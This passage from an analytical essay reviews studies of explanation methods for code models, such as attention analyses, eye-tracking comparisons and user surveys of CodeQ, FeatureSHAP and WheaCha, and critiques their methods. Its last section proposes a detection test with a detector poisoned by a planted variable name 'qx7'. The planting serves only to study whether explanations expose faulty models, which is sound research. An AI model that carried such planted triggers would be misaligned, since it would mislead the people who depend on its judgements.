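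Kou and colleagues also examined 211 wrong solutions by CodeGen and GPT-4, and judged that attention patterns could explain 57 of them (27%). In 25 of the 57, the model had attended to the right word but misinterpreted it. For example, CodeGen calculated a factorial when the task was to find a Bell number.

That leaves 32 errors, or 15%, that Kou and colleagues attribute to missed words. But by BERT masking, which they used for this analysis, CodeGen's top ten words left out 31% of the marked words across all tasks. Missed words are so common that some may have nothing to do with the error. Checking how often the model missed marked words on tasks it solved correctly would provide a comparison.

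### Where programmers look

Other researchers have tracked programmers' attention while they work. *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (2024) summarises two studies with different results. Paltenghi and Pradel (2021) found that attention weights in small networks did not align well with programmers' visual attention during code summarisation. Later, Paltenghi and other colleagues found that CodeGen's attention favoured parts of the code similar to those programmers focused on when answering questions about it. The studies used different models and tasks, so it is unclear which difference explains the contrast.

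*Where to Look When Repairing Code?* (2023) also compares programmers with each other, which makes its scores easier to interpret. The attention of two program-repair models, SequenceR and Recoder, correlated with that of developers at 0.35 and 0.44, while the correlation between developers was 0.56. Recoder came fairly close to the agreement between developers, but the developers were clearly better at repairing the code.

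Where developers look is only a rough guide to what they are thinking about. *Follow-up Attention* (2022) uses visual attention as a proxy for the code developers have in mind. But a developer may look at a line for a long time because it is confusing, and understand an important but familiar loop at a glance.

Researchers can also train a model to match human attention. In *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code* (2026), a Transformer fine-tuned on eye-tracking data predicted a group's visual attention about as well as individual participants' attention matched their group's. The model predicts where people tend to look, and it could do so accurately even if a code model needs quite different tokens to write `else`. The paper separately hypothesizes that this training might make a model's responses more human-like.

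### Favourable ratings

After marking their own tokens, the participants in the CodeQ study saw visualisations of the rationales for the same examples. They also rated how useful CodeQ was for several purposes.

| Statement about CodeQ | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Useful for fine-tuning a model | 89% | 0% |
| Useful for interpreting a model's output | 84% | 3% |
| Useful for inferring causal relationships | 81% | 8% |
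| Useful for debugging a model | 56% | 22% |
| Syntax view is informative for code completion | 78% | 0% |
| Syntax view is easy to read | 52% | 21% |

Khati and colleagues chose their 37 participants for relevant experience rather than at random. Even with a random sample of developers that size, the 52% for readability would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

The participants agreed with 53.6% of the rationales for code completion, although these hardly overlapped with the tokens they had marked themselves. Asking developers whether they agree with an explanation they have seen is therefore a weaker test than having them mark the tokens beforehand. Most tokens in a short program have some connection to the next one, and a reader can usually think of a reason why they might matter.

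The 81% for causal relationships reflects participants' opinions of the tool, since the study did not check whether the relationships they inferred were correct. A participant who sees the docstring in the rationale for `sorted` could overlook the redundant cue in the function's name and still rate CodeQ highly. A proper test would have people who had seen the rationales predict the effects of several deletions, check those predictions by running the model, and compare their accuracy with that of people who had not seen the rationales.

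Vitale and colleagues also surveyed 37 people about FeatureSHAP, including 26 PhD or master's students and seven people from industry. After looking at six examples, they gave median ratings of 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. For faithfulness, they judged whether the most strongly highlighted parts of the input were also the most important ones behind the output, but their answers measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

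The survey also had no other explanations for comparison. Mixing some random highlighting into the survey would have shown whether participants noticed the difference.

People's impressions can also disagree with measurements of overlap. Kou and colleagues showed 22 students the ten words that each of three methods ranked highest, for eight tasks that CodeGen had attempted. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how well each method matched their own attention, the students rated SHAP 5.13, a gradient method 4.59 and attention weights 3.62. But when Kou and colleagues compared CodeGen's top ten words with the words they themselves had marked, the gradient method scored 49% and SHAP 41%. The students may have considered different words important, or preferred SHAP for another reason.

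After seeing these explanations, 14 of the 22 students still expressed a lack of trust in the model. Kou and colleagues see a need for richer explanations, but distrust was also reasonable, since the model solved only 24% of the tasks.

Wang and colleagues found a similar reaction in an earlier version of their work on WheaCha. They asked 32 data scientists to rate two sets of explanations, both made up of methods from the training data. The methods in one set had similar wheat to the method in question, and those in the other were similar to it as a whole. On a five-point scale, the examples with similar wheat scored 3.9 for giving insight into the model and 3.1 for making participants comfortable with using it. The other set scored 1.8 and 1.2.

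In interviews, participants who gave low comfort scores said the explanations were accurate, but the model seemed to rely on almost random features of the text. An accurate explanation of a bad model should make people less comfortable using it, so a low comfort score does not necessarily count against the explanation.

The gap between the two sets may be partly due to the instructions, because Wang and colleagues told participants beforehand that their technique finds the programs the model learned from. The ratings also cannot establish that those programs influenced the prediction. Testing that would require retraining the model without them.

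### Spotting a faulty model

Wang and colleagues tested the version of WheaCha presented at SPLASH by asking participants to use explanations to identify faulty models, such as ones trained on wrong labels or on biased data with misleading patterns. The abstract reports "far higher accuracy" with WheaCha than with SIVAND, counterfactual explanations, integrated gradients or SHAP, but gives no figures.

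This is more relevant evidence of usefulness than the ratings, because participants could get the task wrong. But the task may suit WheaCha. If a model has learned to call any method with a variable named `swapped` a sort, the fault is easy to see in an explanation that contains only that name. It is harder to see with SHAP, which gives a score to every token in the method. Some of WheaCha's advantage could come from its short explanations. Showing participants the same number of tokens from each explanation technique would remove this difference in length.

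The result also doesn't establish that causal explanations are more useful than correlational ones. Participants did worse with SIVAND, counterfactual explanations and SHAP than with WheaCha, but those three methods all involve running the model on edited programs. Participants could also identify a faulty model without understanding what was wrong with it.

Cito and colleagues also measured accuracy. Their participants made 26 correct judgements out of 30, but this result is hard to interpret without a comparison group. If the model was right in 24 of the cases, for example, someone who always trusted it would have scored 24 without reading any explanations.

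Khati and colleagues asked participants whether each output was correct before showing them the rationales. Asking again afterwards would have shown whether participants' answers improved. However, eight of the ten outputs were wrong, so a participant who only became more suspicious would also have given more correct answers. A better test would include equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs.

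Such a test could also detect harm from explanations. One participant in the FeatureSHAP survey worried about mistakenly accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well but ignored the others. Vitale and colleagues respond that explanations should support a developer's decision and not replace it, but their survey did not measure how often people make this mistake.

### Local and global explanations

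None of these studies compares local and global explanations on the same task. Khati and colleagues argue that developers need global explanations, but the rationales their participants assessed came from ten individual examples. The participants in the SPLASH experiment had to judge a whole model. A global explanation might seem more suitable for that, but WheaCha explains one prediction at a time.

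A direct comparison of local and global explanations could use two vulnerability detectors, one of them trained on data containing the planted variable name `qx7`. One group of developers would see explanations of ten predictions, another would see a chart summarising thousands, and both would try to identify the faulty detector. Either kind of explanation could miss the fault. A chart of syntax categories would count `qx7` together with all other identifiers, and if the name appears in 5% of functions, a random sample of ten would miss it about 60% of the time.
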